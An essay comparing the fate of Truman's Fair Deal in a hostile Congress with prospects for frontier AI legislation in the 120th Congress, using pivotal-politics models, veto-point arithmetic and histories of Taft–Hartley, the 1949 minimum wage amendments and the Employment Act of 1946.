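# Narrow Bills in a Hostile Congress: What Truman's Fair Deal Suggests for Frontier AI Law

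## Two stalled programs: the Fair Deal and frontier AI legislation

The Fair Deal was the domestic program of Harry S. Truman, president of the United States from 1945 to 1953. Truman asked Congress for national health insurance, federal aid to schools, a permanent agency against job discrimination, public housing and a higher minimum wage, among other measures. An informal alliance of Republicans and conservative Southern Democrats defeated the largest of these requests, but many of the smaller ones and a few substantial ones became law.

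Broad federal legislation on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models and the companies that train them, has so far stalled, as the broad Fair Deal program did. Members of Congress have proposed comprehensive frameworks, single bills that would set most of the rules for the field, with duties on developers, an enforcing agency and penalties, but none had become law as of early December 2026. It is unclear whether smaller parts of these frameworks will pass, but the Truman years offer evidence on whether the parts of a broad program pass when opponents block the whole. For AI, those parts would be narrow bills that each do one limited thing, such as requiring companies to report safety incidents, funding research or controlling chip exports.

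Truman proposed laws to a Congress that did not want them, whereas from January 2027 a Democratic majority in Congress will propose laws that a Republican president, Donald Trump, may refuse to sign. Bills can fail in either case, but at different stages and for lack of different votes.

### What Truman asked for and what Congress passed

Truman presented the program in stages. In September 1945, weeks after the end of the Second World War, he sent Congress a message with 21 points. Some were major proposals, including full-employment legislation, a broad housing program and a permanent version of the wartime committee on fair employment. Others were more routine, such as selling surplus ships, stockpiling defense materials and paying federal officials better. Truman sent no draft bills and expected Congress to write them, so the committees had a large say in how much of each point survived.

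A second message, on November 19, 1945, dealt with health. It had five parts:

- construction of hospitals
- more public health, maternal and child care services
- medical education and research
- compulsory national insurance to prepay medical costs
- insurance against wages lost through sickness and disability

Hospital construction became law within a year. National health insurance never did under Truman.

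Truman gave the program its name later still, in the State of the Union address of January 5, 1949, when he said that every individual "has a right to expect from his government a fair deal." By then his list of proposals had grown to include aid to education, abolition of the poll tax, a law against lynching, a farm program, a Department of Welfare, wider Social Security coverage, an increase in the minimum wage from 40 to 75 cents an hour, and repeal of the Taft–Hartley Act, a 1947 law that restricted labor unions. The term "Fair Deal" now covers Truman's whole domestic agenda from 1945 on.

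Later accounts tend to repeat the judgment of Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had advised Truman. Neustadt considered aid to education, national health insurance, the fair employment commission and the repeal of Taft–Hartley the four most important proposals. Congress debated all four at length and rejected them, but it passed enough smaller and less controversial measures for liberals to claim some success. Neustadt's list of measures passed in 1949 and 1950 includes a doubled hospital construction program, loans for rural telephones, soil conservation, grants for planning public works and the closing of a loophole in the antitrust laws.

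Neustadt had worked for Truman and had some reason to count generously. A more awkward problem with the summary is that "smaller" and "less controversial" are different things. ProQuest's *Eighty-First Congress*, a reference summary of the 1949–1950 sessions, lists the Housing Act of July 1949, the minimum wage increase of October 1949, the National Science Foundation in May 1950 and the expansion of Social Security in August 1950. These were substantial measures. The Housing Act alone provided for 810,000 units of low-income housing over six years, and Robert Taft of Ohio, the leading conservative Republican in the Senate, had cosponsored its public housing subsidies. Size alone did not decide a bill's fate. The outcome probably depended on whether a bill suited the pivot, the legislator whose vote decides whether it clears a given stage.

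The timing of the Korean War also hurt the Fair Deal. When the war began in June 1950, military spending became the government's top budget priority, and little of the remaining program survived.

### The conservative coalition

The alliance that stopped Truman formed in 1937, eight years before he took office, when Franklin Roosevelt, at the height of his electoral strength, tried to add six justices to the Supreme Court. Conservative Democrats led the fight against the plan, while Republicans deliberately kept quiet and let the Democrats split. That December, Senator Josiah Bailey, a North Carolina Democrat, released a "Conservative Manifesto" that called for a balanced budget, respect for states' rights and an end to union violence. Republican gains in the 1938 elections then gave the two groups enough votes to defeat liberal bills regularly.

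The conservative coalition was a voting pattern with no formal membership, in which most Republicans sided with conservative Democrats, mainly from the South. It was strongest on labor questions. Taft was its most important Republican. Its leading Democrats were Senator Richard Russell of Georgia and, in the House, Howard W. Smith of Virginia and Carl Vinson of Georgia. According to the historian James T. Patterson, coalition members broadly opposed the growth of federal power, deficit spending, industrial unions and most welfare programs. Many of the Southerners also had reason to resist Truman because his civil rights proposals threatened segregation.

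Party control of Congress changed twice under Truman, and the coalition outlasted both changes. Democrats held both houses in the 79th Congress (1945–46). Republicans won both in 1946 and controlled the 80th Congress. Democrats won them back in 1948, when Truman also won a full term, and kept them with thinner majorities in the 82nd Congress (1951–52).

Democrats had enough seats in the 81st Congress (1949–1950) to pass the Fair Deal, but many of them did not fully support it. According to ProQuest, they held 263 House seats to the Republicans' 171, and 54 Senate seats to 42. A trade union magazine counted only 38 of the 96 senators as wholeheartedly committed to the liberal program, short of a simple majority. Northern Democrats backed the administration's social welfare measures 91% of the time and Southern Democrats 46%.

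The coalition also formed only on certain issues. Southern conservatives liked federal spending on farms and rural areas, and they voted with the liberals on those bills. The number of Democratic seats was therefore a poor guide to a bill's chances unless one also knew its subject. Over the life of the coalition, 230 to 260 House Democrats were enough to pass a farm program, while more than 280 were not enough to pass the unions' priorities.

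### Where a bill can die

A blocking coalition is any group that can stop a bill by controlling a single veto point, a stage at which a bill can fail. It does not need a majority of Congress. The four main veto points of Truman's time still exist, but they now work differently.

Most bills go first to a committee, and most die there. In the 1940s, members became chairmen by seniority. Southern Democrats rarely faced serious Republican opponents, so they served longest and chaired many committees. A chairman could kill a bill by never bringing it to a vote. Chairs are less independent now. After the 1974 elections, House Democrats removed three senior Southern chairmen, and chairs have since had to keep their party's support.

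After a major House bill leaves its committee, it usually needs a rule, which is a resolution from the Rules Committee that brings the bill to the floor and sets the terms of debate. The Rules Committee had twelve members in Truman's time, and a few of its Southern Democrats could join its Republicans to deny a rule to a bill that most of the House supported. They could also keep a bill from going to conference, where the two houses settle the differences between their versions.

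In January 1949 the incoming Democratic majority adopted the 21-day rule to get around this. If the Rules Committee held up a bill for 21 days, the chairman of the committee that had approved it could ask to take it to the floor directly. The rule did not help a bill whose own chairman opposed it, and the House dropped it in January 1951, after the 1950 elections had cut the Democratic majority. Today the Speaker in effect picks the majority's members of the Rules Committee, so the committee, which once obstructed the party leadership, now mostly serves it.

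The obstacle in the Senate is the filibuster, the use of unlimited debate to keep a bill from a vote. The only formal way to end one is a cloture vote. Early in Truman's presidency, cloture required two-thirds of the senators voting. From March 1949 it required two-thirds of the whole Senate, or 64 of 96, so 33 senators could block a bill indefinitely. Opponents of civil rights laws relied on the filibuster, and no civil rights bill overcame one during Truman's presidency.

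In 1975, the Senate lowered the threshold for ending a filibuster to three-fifths, now 60 of 100 votes. Filibustering has since become much easier. Mesa explains in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* that senators once had to hold the floor and keep talking, whereas now one senator can just object, and 41 can block a bill that the majority supports. Budget reconciliation bills can pass with 51 votes, but they must deal with spending and taxes. Reconciliation might therefore work for AI research funding, but it would be poorly suited to imposing safety duties on developers.

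The last veto point is the president, whose veto Congress can override only by a two-thirds vote of the members voting in each house. This didn't obstruct the Fair Deal, since Truman wanted the bills. He used the veto to block conservative legislation, and he usually succeeded. Of the 180 bills that he vetoed and returned, Congress enacted 12 over his veto. One of the 12 was the Internal Security Act of September 1950, which ProQuest describes as an attempt to expose Communist organizations by making them register.

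### The Congress that meets in January 2027

The elections of November 3, 2026 gave Democrats both houses of the 120th Congress, which will sit through 2027 and 2028. Lee (2026), in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, reported on December 4 that the party had won 260 House seats, with two races uncalled. Republicans have 173 so far. No party has had a larger House majority since the 1990 elections, when Democrats won 267 seats. The two uncalled races, in Louisiana's 5th and 6th districts, go to runoffs on December 12 (Skinner 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). Democrats will therefore end with 260 to 262 seats, slightly fewer than they had under Truman in 1949.

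The new Senate majority is 56 to 44, according to The Irish Times' *Chuck Schumer defeats Chris Van Hollen to keep US Senate Democratic leadership* (2026). It consists of 54 Democrats and two independents who sit with them. Democrats took nine seats from Republicans, eight of them in states that Trump carried in 2024, including Kansas, Mississippi and Texas. Some of the new senators will have to answer to fairly conservative voters. This group is the new Congress's closest parallel to the Southern Democrats of 1949, but the resemblance is weak because the incoming members have no shared record of voting with Republicans on AI or anything else.

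Chuck Schumer of New York will be majority leader. On December 1, Senate Democrats chose him by secret ballot over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, whom progressive groups had backed (MPR News, *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026). Van Hollen had six public supporters and received 12 votes, according to Lee's *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* (2026).

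AI came up in that contest. In a November 19 letter to both candidates, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote that the Senate was "acting too slowly" on AI and asked that the next leader have a plan for regulation on the first day (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). His requests included support for outside evaluation of AI systems and clear rules for holding companies accountable. He also wanted the Senate to consider a select committee on AI and a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. Senate Democrats were by then debating how to set guardrails quickly in the new Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). So the majority has some appetite for legislation but no agreed bill yet. Like Truman's 21 points, Hickenlooper's list includes both sweeping and modest proposals.

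Appetite is also not votes. The table assumes that every member votes and that every Democrat, along with the two independents, supports the bill.

| Step in the 120th Congress | Votes required | Democratic votes | Republican votes still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260–262 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260–262 | 28–30 |
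| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Passing a bill in the House is the easy part, because Democrats can lose at least 42 of their own members and still win the vote. The political scientist Michele Swers told Lee that small groups within a party gain influence when its majority is narrow, as House majorities have usually been in recent years. This majority is wide enough that no small group can block a bill.

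The number of Republican senators Democrats need depends heavily on whether Trump would sign the bill. If he would, they need four. If not, they need 11, a quarter of the Republicans in the chamber, along with about one in six House Republicans. Every Democrat would also have to vote for the bill, because each defection adds another Republican to the number required. Which AI bills Trump would sign is unknown, and most forecasts about federal AI law before 2029 depend on a guess about it.

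Democrats could try to remove the filibuster. A simple majority of senators can change how the rule works by setting a new precedent, known as the nuclear option, and with 56 votes Democrats could lose five and still succeed. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) reported that the party is divided over whether to try. Van Hollen wanted to end the filibuster. Schumer, who led an attempt to weaken it in 2022, has declined to commit either way since the election, according to Mesa.

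Ending the filibuster may matter less for AI law than the attention it gets suggests. The Independent Voter News commentary *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) argued that Trump's veto could make even sweeping reform ineffective until 2029, and the arithmetic mostly supports this. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators, more than the 60 needed to end a filibuster. The filibuster can therefore change the final outcome only for a bill that Trump would sign but that fewer than four Republican senators would help bring to a vote. Such a bill is possible but would be unusual. Ending the filibuster would still change who has to block a bill. Under the present rule, 41 Republican senators can stop an AI bill before it reaches the president. Without the rule, Democrats could send the bill to Trump, who would have to sign it or veto it in public.

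In this respect, the 80th Congress is a closer guide to 2027 than the years when Truman pressed the Fair Deal on a Democratic Congress. With the parties reversed, the situation was similar: in 1947 and 1948, Republicans controlled both houses and faced a Democratic president who could veto their bills. That Congress still enacted one major, bitterly contested law, the Taft–Hartley Act. Truman vetoed it in June 1947, and the Senate overrode him by 68 votes to 25, with almost half of the Democrats who voted joining the Republicans. To override a veto, Democrats in 2027 would need a smaller share of the president's party than that. But the Republicans of 1947 had the support of a bloc of Southern Democrats who had been voting with them for ten years, and no comparable bloc of Republicans has yet formed behind a federal AI law.

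## Why a blocking coalition lets some bills through

Legislators who can stop a bill compare it with existing law, and they have no reason to stop a bill they prefer. A simple model of this comparison from political science explains well why a mild bill can pass where a strong one fails. The model is less useful when sponsors split a package into separate bills, because it represents each bill only by how much it regulates.

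### Pivots and the gridlock interval

In *Pivotal Politics*, the political scientist Keith Krehbiel argued that a bill's fate depends on the member whose vote ends a filibuster or completes a veto override. A bare majority is not enough if that member prefers existing law.

Picture AI law as a line from 0, no regulation, to 100, the strictest rules anyone proposes. Each legislator has a favorite point on the line and supports whichever is closer to it, the bill or the existing law. Magazinnik, in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a course at MIT, gives the order of moves:

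1. The median legislator, who has half the chamber on either side, proposes a bill or accepts existing law.
2. The filibuster pivot decides whether to end debate.
3. The president signs or vetoes the bill.
4. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes.

Suppose the median is at 60, the filibuster pivot is at 40, and the president will sign. The pivot accepts any bill no farther from 40 than existing law is. If existing law is at *q*, below 40, the strictest bill the pivot will accept is at 80 − *q*.

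| Existing law | Strictest bill the pivot accepts | Bill the median proposes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 60 |
| 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 45 | 45 (no change) | None |

In the last row, most of the chamber wants stricter rules but can't pass them, because existing law is already stricter than the pivot would like.

Attempts to weaken the rules can fail in the same way. Say that any cut needs the consent of another pivot, at 75. Every existing law between 40 and 75 then stays where it is, because the pivot at 40 blocks increases and the pivot at 75 blocks cuts. This range is called the gridlock interval. A hostile president widens it, because supporters then need 67 senators instead of 60 and have to satisfy a more skeptical member, perhaps at 30. A law at 35 that they could have tightened with 60 votes is now stuck.

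Magazinnik concludes from the model that Congress passes fewer laws when the interval is wide, and that the changes it does make are often large, because only laws far from the center can be changed. Krehbiel adds that gridlock can occur even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, and that bills usually pass with bipartisan coalitions.

For most of Truman's program, the pivot was easier to satisfy than this suggests. Truman would sign liberal bills, and senators of the 1940s rarely filibustered anything except civil rights. Caughey's *The Unsolid South* (2018) therefore treats the median senator as the pivot on most liberal economic bills of the period.

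The first row of the table also shows how much the outcome can depend on who makes the offer. The pivot would much prefer a law at 40 but accepts the median's proposal of 60, because the alternative is 10. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal worked out this logic in 1978 for officials who offer voters a take-it-or-leave-it budget. The officials can ask for more when the fallback is worse for the voters.

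If everyone knew everyone else's preferred policy, vetoes would be rare, because Congress would offer the bill it liked best among those the president would sign. Charles Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000) examines cases where Congress is unsure what the president will accept. A president may then veto a tolerable bill in the hope of a better one, and Congress may return with concessions.

Facing the threat of a veto, Republicans made repeated concessions on their tax cuts in 1947 and 1948, but they aimed them at Southern Democrats, whose votes they needed for an override. Caughey describes three bills. Republicans first planned to cut income taxes by 20% across the board, then changed the first bill to cut them by 30% for low incomes, 20% for middle incomes and 10% for high ones. Only a third of Southern Democrats in the House supported the revised bill, and it fell two votes short of a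 veto-proof majority. The second bill delayed the cuts until 1948. It won two-thirds of the House but not of the Senate. The third bill cut rates by 12.6% on income up to $2,000 and by 7.4% on most income above that, and added exemptions that Democrats had sponsored. Truman vetoed it, and the Senate overrode him by 78 votes to 11. Of the 16 senators who voted for the third bill after opposing the first two, ten were Southerners.

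### Splitting a package or joining two bills

Republicans got their tax cut by making it smaller, which the model can represent as a move along a single line. A sponsor can also drop one subject from a bill and keep another, but the model can't represent that because it assumes every member ranks policies on one dimension. Magazinnik lists this among the model's main assumptions. The model also assumes that members can freely amend bills, and it leaves out parties, interest groups and local spending projects.

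A bill with several parts requires a different calculation. Suppose two groups, proposers and blockers, must both agree before a bill passes, and each accepts a bill if its parts together leave that group better off than existing law does. The figures below are invented.

| Bill | Value to blockers | Value to proposers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting alone | +2 | +3 | Passes |
| Licensing alone | −5 | +6 | Fails |
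| Reporting with licensing | −3 | +9 | Fails |
| Audits alone | −3 | +5 | Fails |
| Preemption alone | +4 | −2 | Fails |
| Audits with preemption | +1 | +3 | Passes |

Splitting the first package, which combines reporting with licensing, lets reporting pass. The blockers would like to know more about what AI companies are doing, but they dislike licensing more than they value the reports, so they block the package. The proposers would gain more from it than the blockers would lose, but nothing in it compensates the blockers.

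Splitting audits and preemption into separate bills is a mistake because neither can pass alone. Blockers dislike audits but badly want preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, and the proposers would accept preemption in exchange for audits. Members of Congress do bargain over preemption, so this trade is more than a theoretical possibility. If the blockers obtained preemption another way, such as through the courts, they would have no reason to accept audits.

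A part can therefore pass by itself only if both groups prefer it to existing law. Its size matters only insofar as it affects how much they value the part.

Even a part that meets this test can fail if the blockers think it will lead to something worse. If they put the chance that reporting leads to licensing at *p*, reporting is worth 2 − 5*p* to them, and they will oppose it when *p* is above 0.4. Opponents of a modest bill often call it a first step, and on these numbers the objection is reasonable if the next step is likely enough. Sponsors might respond by adding an expiry date or an explicit ban on licensing, but their own supporters may dislike both.

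Proposers can also refuse the reporting bill. They gain 3 from reporting now and 9 from the whole package. If they think taking the reporting bill would end the push for licensing, and that waiting gives them more than a one-in-three chance of the package, they do better to wait. Whether they are right depends on elections they cannot predict well.

The risk of amendment can also lead a chair to block a bill. In the earlier example, existing law is at 20 on the line, the committee chair at 35 and the chamber's median at 60. The chair would accept a bill at 40. But if members on the floor can amend it up to 60, the result is 25 points from the chair's preferred position, while existing law is only 15 points away. The chair therefore holds back the bill, even though both the chair and the majority prefer the original version to existing law. A narrow bill has a better chance when its sponsors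 can credibly promise to keep it narrow.

### How Southern Democrats voted

We can check this account against the conservative coalition's voting record. In *Was the South Pivotal?*, Katznelson and Mulroy examined 1,898 House votes and 2,533 Senate votes on policy from 1933 to 1952. They divided Congress into Republicans, Southern Democrats and other Democrats. They defined the South as the 17 states that required racial segregation, including border states such as Missouri and Delaware.

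Southern Democrats counted as pivotal on a vote if the "yes" votes of the other two groups fell short of a majority and there were enough Southern Democrats to make up the difference. In the Senate, they also counted as pivotal if they could have denied a winning majority the two-thirds it needed for cloture. On votes about the period's 100 most significant laws, Southern Democrats were pivotal 67% of the time in the House and 77% in the Senate.

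Those figures are less impressive than they seem, because any large group in a divided chamber will often have enough votes to change the result. By the same measure, other Democrats were pivotal on 63% of the House votes and 72% of the Senate votes, and Republicans on 56% and 61%. Southern Democrats stood out more for their willingness to change sides.

To measure that, Katznelson and Mulroy compared how similarly the groups voted. Their likeness score is 100 minus the gap between two groups' percentages of "yes" votes. If 80% of Southern Democrats and 40% of other Democrats vote yes, the score is 60. They counted scores above 70 as high, which gave them four kinds of vote:

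- **Partisan:** Southern Democrats voted like other Democrats and unlike Republicans.
- **Cross-partisan:** they voted like both groups.
- **Sectional:** they voted like neither.
- **Disloyal:** they voted like Republicans and unlike other Democrats.

In the four Congresses from 1933 to 1940, Southern Democrats diverged from the rest of their party on fewer than 13% of votes in either house. Between the Congresses of 1941–42 and 1943–44, the share of such disloyal votes rose from 9% to 17% in the House and from 2% to 15% in the Senate. In the House of 1943–44, 82% of the disloyal votes concerned one of the 100 most significant laws, compared with 41% of all votes.

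Southern Democrats broke with their party on some subjects much earlier than on others. On civil rights, they usually voted differently from both Republicans and other Democrats from the start. On labor, they supported their party in the early New Deal, then voted more like Republicans on 71% of votes in the House of 1937–38 and on 90% in the next House. They made a similar shift on regulation, price controls and job placement in the 1940s. By 1951–52, they diverged from other Democrats on more than a third of all House votes and about half of those on domestic policy. Katznelson and Mulroy avoid the term "conservative coalition" partly because it suggests a more general defection than they found.

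Attitudes toward labor bills changed first, and scholars disagree about why. Sean Farhang and Ira Katznelson argued that Southern members came to see unions as a threat to segregation. In the 1930s these members had judged labor bills much as they judged other economic bills, but by the 1940s they saw them mainly as bills about race. Caughey accepts much of this but points out that the reaction against unions was national and especially strong in rural areas. Republicans also became more hostile to unions in those years. *Public Opinion, Organized Labor, and the Limits of New Deal Liberalism, 1936–1945*, which draws on early opinion polls, finds that the reaction was most severe in the South but also divided Northern Democrats. Unions were therefore a good campaign issue for conservatives, apart from race.

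Caughey objects more broadly to treating the South as a bloc. Southern members organized formally only on civil rights. On economic questions they ranged from Harry Byrd of Virginia, an arch-conservative, to Claude Pepper of Florida, a committed liberal. Caughey therefore estimated each member's position separately, using only votes on economic regulation and social welfare, and defined the South as the 11 states of the former Confederacy. By the mid-1940s, the typical Southern Democrat was about midway between the typical Republican and the typical Northern Democrat. In the Congress of 1949–50, a liberal economic bill that divided members from left to right needed the support of between half and two-thirds of Southern Democrats.

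On this account, sponsors needed to win over only enough Southern moderates, not the whole South, and those moderates could change their minds. From one Congress to the next, 80–90% of Southern Democrats kept their seats, so most of the group's shift to the right came from sitting members who changed how they voted. Caughey attributes the shift largely to their white constituents, who had turned against unions and parts of the New Deal while still supporting other parts. Members' votes and voters' opinions moved together, which suggests this link but does not prove it. Still, this explanation fits the history better than a fixed regional veto does.

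The House Rules Committee's *History and Jurisdiction* describes conservatives as dominating the committee from 1937 to 1961. The bills they held back never reached a floor vote, so studies of recorded votes probably understate how much the coalition blocked. Eric Schickler and Kathryn Pearson, who studied the committee from 1937 to 1952, found that it also sent conservative bills to the floor even though most Democrats opposed them.

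A House majority could sometimes overrule the Rules Committee. In 1937 the committee's Republicans and conservative Southerners refused to release the bill that became the Fair Labor Standards Act, which set the first lasting national minimum wage. Supporters collected 218 signatures on a discharge petition, the device by which a House majority takes a bill away from a committee. The House then voted to send the bill back, and passed a revised version in May 1938 only after a second petition. According to Caughey, two supporters of the bill won Southern Senate primaries, and this helped to turn the House, as did a Gallup poll that showed wide public support. Few bills had that kind of help. Members were still arguing over the committee's power in January 1950, when opponents of the 21-day rule first tried to repeal it. According to Postell's *Debate on repeal of the 21-day rule*, some members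 defended committee power as a source of expertise and regular order, while others thought that committees put too many obstacles in the way of a majority.

### The minimum wage bargain of 1949

The 1938 law won some of its support by exempting farm and domestic workers, many of them Black Southerners. It still raised costs for Southern manufacturers who relied on low wages. In 1949 Congress again traded exemptions for support when it raised the minimum wage from 40 to 75 cents an hour.

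The increase was large on paper but modest for most employers, because wages had risen a great deal since 1938. By 1949, average factory pay was around $1.40 an hour, so even the new minimum was well below what most industrial workers earned. In terms of the model, inflation had moved existing law so far from the center that many conservatives could accept a large correction.

The administration had also wanted the law to reach more workers. Instead, the House replaced its committee's bill with a substitute by Wingate Lucas, a Texas Democrat, that kept the 75-cent rate but narrowed the law's coverage. Much of that narrowing survived in the final act. As in the example of audits and preemption, liberals got the rate they wanted in a law that also included limits conservatives wanted. It is hard to know whether the rate would have passed without those limits.

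The 1949 amendments extended the minimum wage to airline workers but probably reduced the total number of workers it covered. Congress broadened the exemption for shops and service businesses, which employed far more people than the airlines did. It also tightened the definition of work connected with producing goods for interstate commerce, so that the work had to be "directly essential" to production rather than just "necessary". The Department of Labor's history of the minimum wage records the expansion to air transport, while histories of the Fair Deal tend to record a reduction in coverage.

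The loss of coverage makes the act a less clear success than the new minimum wage alone suggests. Workers who were still covered got a much higher minimum, but some of those who lost coverage had no federal minimum at all. If the act counts as a Fair Deal victory, it was won partly by narrowing coverage.

### Taft–Hartley and the failure to repeal it

The same coalition could also pass laws when it had enough votes. For a decade, Republicans and Southern Democrats had tried to limit the power of unions, but Roosevelt and then Truman blocked them, and they achieved little beyond a fairly ineffective wartime law on strikes. The Republican victories of 1946 gave the coalition enough votes to override a veto.

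The Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 banned the closed shop, in which an employer may hire only union members, and allowed states to prohibit weaker forms of compulsory union membership. It was a broad bill that changed much of federal labor law at once. It passed because the members of Congress who had usually been able to block liberal labor bills supported it.

Southern votes were essential to the override in the Senate. Caughey counts 17 Southern Democrats who voted to override Truman's veto and four who voted to sustain it. Caughey says five switched votes would have saved the veto, but with a recorded vote of 68 to 25, it would have taken seven. Either way, a less conservative group of Southern senators could have stopped the bill in that form.

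After Democrats won back Congress in 1948, most observers expected them to repeal the Taft–Hartley Act. Truman would sign a repeal, so its supporters needed only a majority in each house, but members who had supported the act still had a majority in both. Hugo Sims, a first-term Democrat from South Carolina, introduced a compromise bill in the House with the administration's quiet backing. It would have removed the act's restrictions on union membership agreements. To win Southern votes, it kept several other parts, including reporting requirements, oaths that union officers were not Communists, and court orders against strikes that threatened a national emergency.

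The compromise won some Southern support, but many of labor's strongest allies would not accept it. John L. Lewis's mine workers and some left-wing unions were especially opposed, and pro-labor members held out for a stronger bill. The House defeated the Sims bill by 211 votes to 183, so 15 switched votes would have passed it. Caughey judges that refusing to compromise hurt labor badly, because the prospects for repeal were arguably never as good again.

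## Laws that only required reports: the Employment Act and coal mine inspection

Labor's allies turned down a compromise on Taft–Hartley in 1949 and got nothing. Three years earlier, supporters of full employment had accepted one that gave up most of what they wanted. They had asked Congress to recognize a right to a job, and they settled for the Employment Act, which made the president report on the economy every year. Coal miners already had a similarly limited law, which from 1941 let federal inspectors enter coal mines and publish what they found but not make an owner fix anything.

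Both laws created a reporting duty, a legal duty to disclose information but not to change conduct. By 1969 the mine law had grown into a strict safety law with closures, fines and prison terms, while the economic report remains only a reporting duty.

### The Full Employment Bill of 1945

Senator James Murray of Montana and three other Democrats introduced the bill that became the Employment Act on January 22, 1945, while Roosevelt was still president. Truman later included it in his 21-point message. The original text in the Congressional Record (1945) declared that everyone who could work and wanted a job had a "right to useful, remunerative, regular, and full-time employment". The government would have to ensure there were enough jobs for all except people still in school and those with full-time housekeeping responsibilities.

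Each year the president would send Congress a "National Production and Employment Budget", prepared in five steps:

1. Estimate the size of the labor force.
2. Estimate how much total spending, public and private, would employ all of it.
3. Forecast how much spending would occur under existing policy.
4. If the forecast fell short, propose ways to encourage more private, state and local spending.
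5. If that would not be enough, propose federal spending to close the rest of the gap.

Suppose full employment required $200 billion of spending and the forecast was $180 billion (both figures are invented). If new incentives could get businesses and consumers to spend $8 billion more, the president would have to propose the remaining $12 billion in federal spending. If the forecast was above $200 billion, the president would propose measures against inflation instead.

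The guarantee was weaker than it sounded, because another section of the bill stated that nothing in it authorized any program or spending. Congress would still have had to pass separate laws for both. In questions and answers printed with the bill, Murray denied that it guaranteed any individual a job. The pressure to act would have come from the bill's procedure, which required the president to publish the size of the shortfall and a plan to fill it, and a joint committee to bring Congress a resolution on the plan by March 1.

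Opponents still had good reason to resist the bill. Once the government had published the size of the gap and accepted a duty to fill it, members of Congress would have found it harder to vote against the money. The bill also let the president speed up or slow down federal spending during the year, within existing appropriations, and Congress is reluctant to give up that kind of power.

### How the guarantee became a report

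The right to a job was weakened before either house voted. A revised draft from June 1945, U.S. Congress' *Full Employment Act of 1945* (1945), replaced the right with "a major goal of national policy". The version that passed the Senate stated that Americans were "entitled to an opportunity" for full-time work. It kept the federal duty to spend whatever full employment required, but only as far as the government's other needs allowed. From fiscal 1948, any such peacetime spending also had to come with a tax program that would prevent a net increase in the national debt over a period of years. The government could still have borrowed in a slump if it planned to repay the money later.

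TIME's *The Congress* reported that the Senate had done what Robert Taft had demanded for months. Alben Barkley, the Democratic majority leader, complained that the employment bill now guaranteed an unemployed person only "the right to seek a job—if he can find one." The Senate passed it on September 28, 1945, by 71 votes to 10, according to Budget Counsel's *Public Laws*.

The House went much further. On December 5 its Committee on Expenditures in the Executive Departments replaced everything after the enacting clause with a new text drafted by Will Whittington, a Mississippi Democrat. U.S. Congress' *S. 380* (1945) contains both versions. The House text mentioned neither a right nor an entitlement, and it dropped "full employment" from the title. The aim was now "a high level of employment", and the government was to avoid competing with private business. An Economic Report replaced the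 National Budget, and the president had to recommend remedies in it only when employment, production or purchasing power was falling short, or when inflation threatened. The House passed the substitute on December 14 by 255 to 126.

The standard history of the bill is *Congress Makes a Law* (1950) by the political scientist Stephen Kemp Bailey. Steelman's *Employment Act of 1946* quotes Bailey's description of the House opponents, who wanted to remove the "dangerous federal commitments and assurances" but were willing to keep some machinery for economic planning and a moderate program of public works. They objected much more to the promise than to the information, as one would expect if blockers judge each part of a package separately.

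In a letter of December 20, 1945, Truman asked Congress for a bill close to the Senate's version, but the two houses reached a compromise closer to the House's. The House approved it 322 to 84 on February 6, 1946, the Senate agreed without a recorded vote two days later, and Truman signed it on February 20.

| | As introduced | Senate version | House version | Final act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to a job | A "right" | "Entitled to an opportunity" | None | None |
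| Goal | Full employment | Full employment | A "high level" of employment | "Maximum employment, production, and purchasing power" |
| Federal spending | Whatever fills the gap | Whatever fills the gap, with taxes to match over time | Planned public works and loans | No specific commitment |
| Annual document | National Budget | National Budget | Economic Report, with remedies only when needed | Economic Report, with a program every year |

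Liberals recovered a little in the final version. U.S. Congress' *Employment Act of 1946* (1946) required the president's report to compare actual employment with the levels the policy called for, and to contain a program in good years as well as bad. But the act also dropped the public works and loans the House had planned. It created a Council of Economic Advisers, with three members whom the Senate had to confirm, and a joint committee of seven senators and seven representatives to study the report. Congress allowed up to $345,000 a year for the council's salaries and $50,000 for the committee.

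The final act received 67 more House votes than the House's own December version. Some of the added votes probably came from liberals who had thought the December version too weak but preferred the compromise to no law.

### What the economic report led to

The council and the joint committee still exist. Murray Weidenbaum, an economist who chaired the council in the early 1980s, considered the act a success because people now widely presume that the government is responsible for the economy's overall performance. A former chairman is not a neutral judge of the act, but other economists also see a large change in policy after the war. DeLong's *Keynesianism, Pennsylvania Avenue Style* calls the act a "convenient marker" of that change. Since the war, no American government has dared to interfere with the automatic stabilizers, the taxes that fall and the benefits that rise when the economy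 weakens.

The Employment Act marked a change in opinion that would probably have reached Washington even if Murray's bill had died in committee. The British government had already accepted responsibility for high employment in a 1944 policy paper, without any statute like the American one.

For about thirty years, Congress had little reason to return to the question. The postwar depression that the bill's supporters feared never came, and Steelman puts the usual unemployment rate of the period at around 5%. Then inflation and unemployment both rose in the 1970s. In 1975 Congress passed a resolution telling the Federal Reserve to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, and in 1977 it wrote those goals into the Federal Reserve Act.

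The best evidence that the wording of 1946 mattered is that "maximum employment," Congress's substitute for a guarantee, later became part of the Federal Reserve's mandate. The Federal Reserve can raise or lower employment by changing interest rates, but it has to weigh employment against stable prices, and no one can sue it for a job.

In 1978 the Humphrey–Hawkins Act amended the Employment Act to set targets for unemployment and inflation. Within five years, unemployment among people aged 20 or over was to be no more than 3%, and inflation no more than 3%. Inflation was then to reach zero by 1988 if that did not interfere with the employment goal. Early drafts had come close to declaring a right to a job. The current text, in GovInfo's *Employment Act of 1946*, keeps the word "right" in a weaker form, making it a national goal to fulfill "the right to full opportunities for useful paid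 employment".

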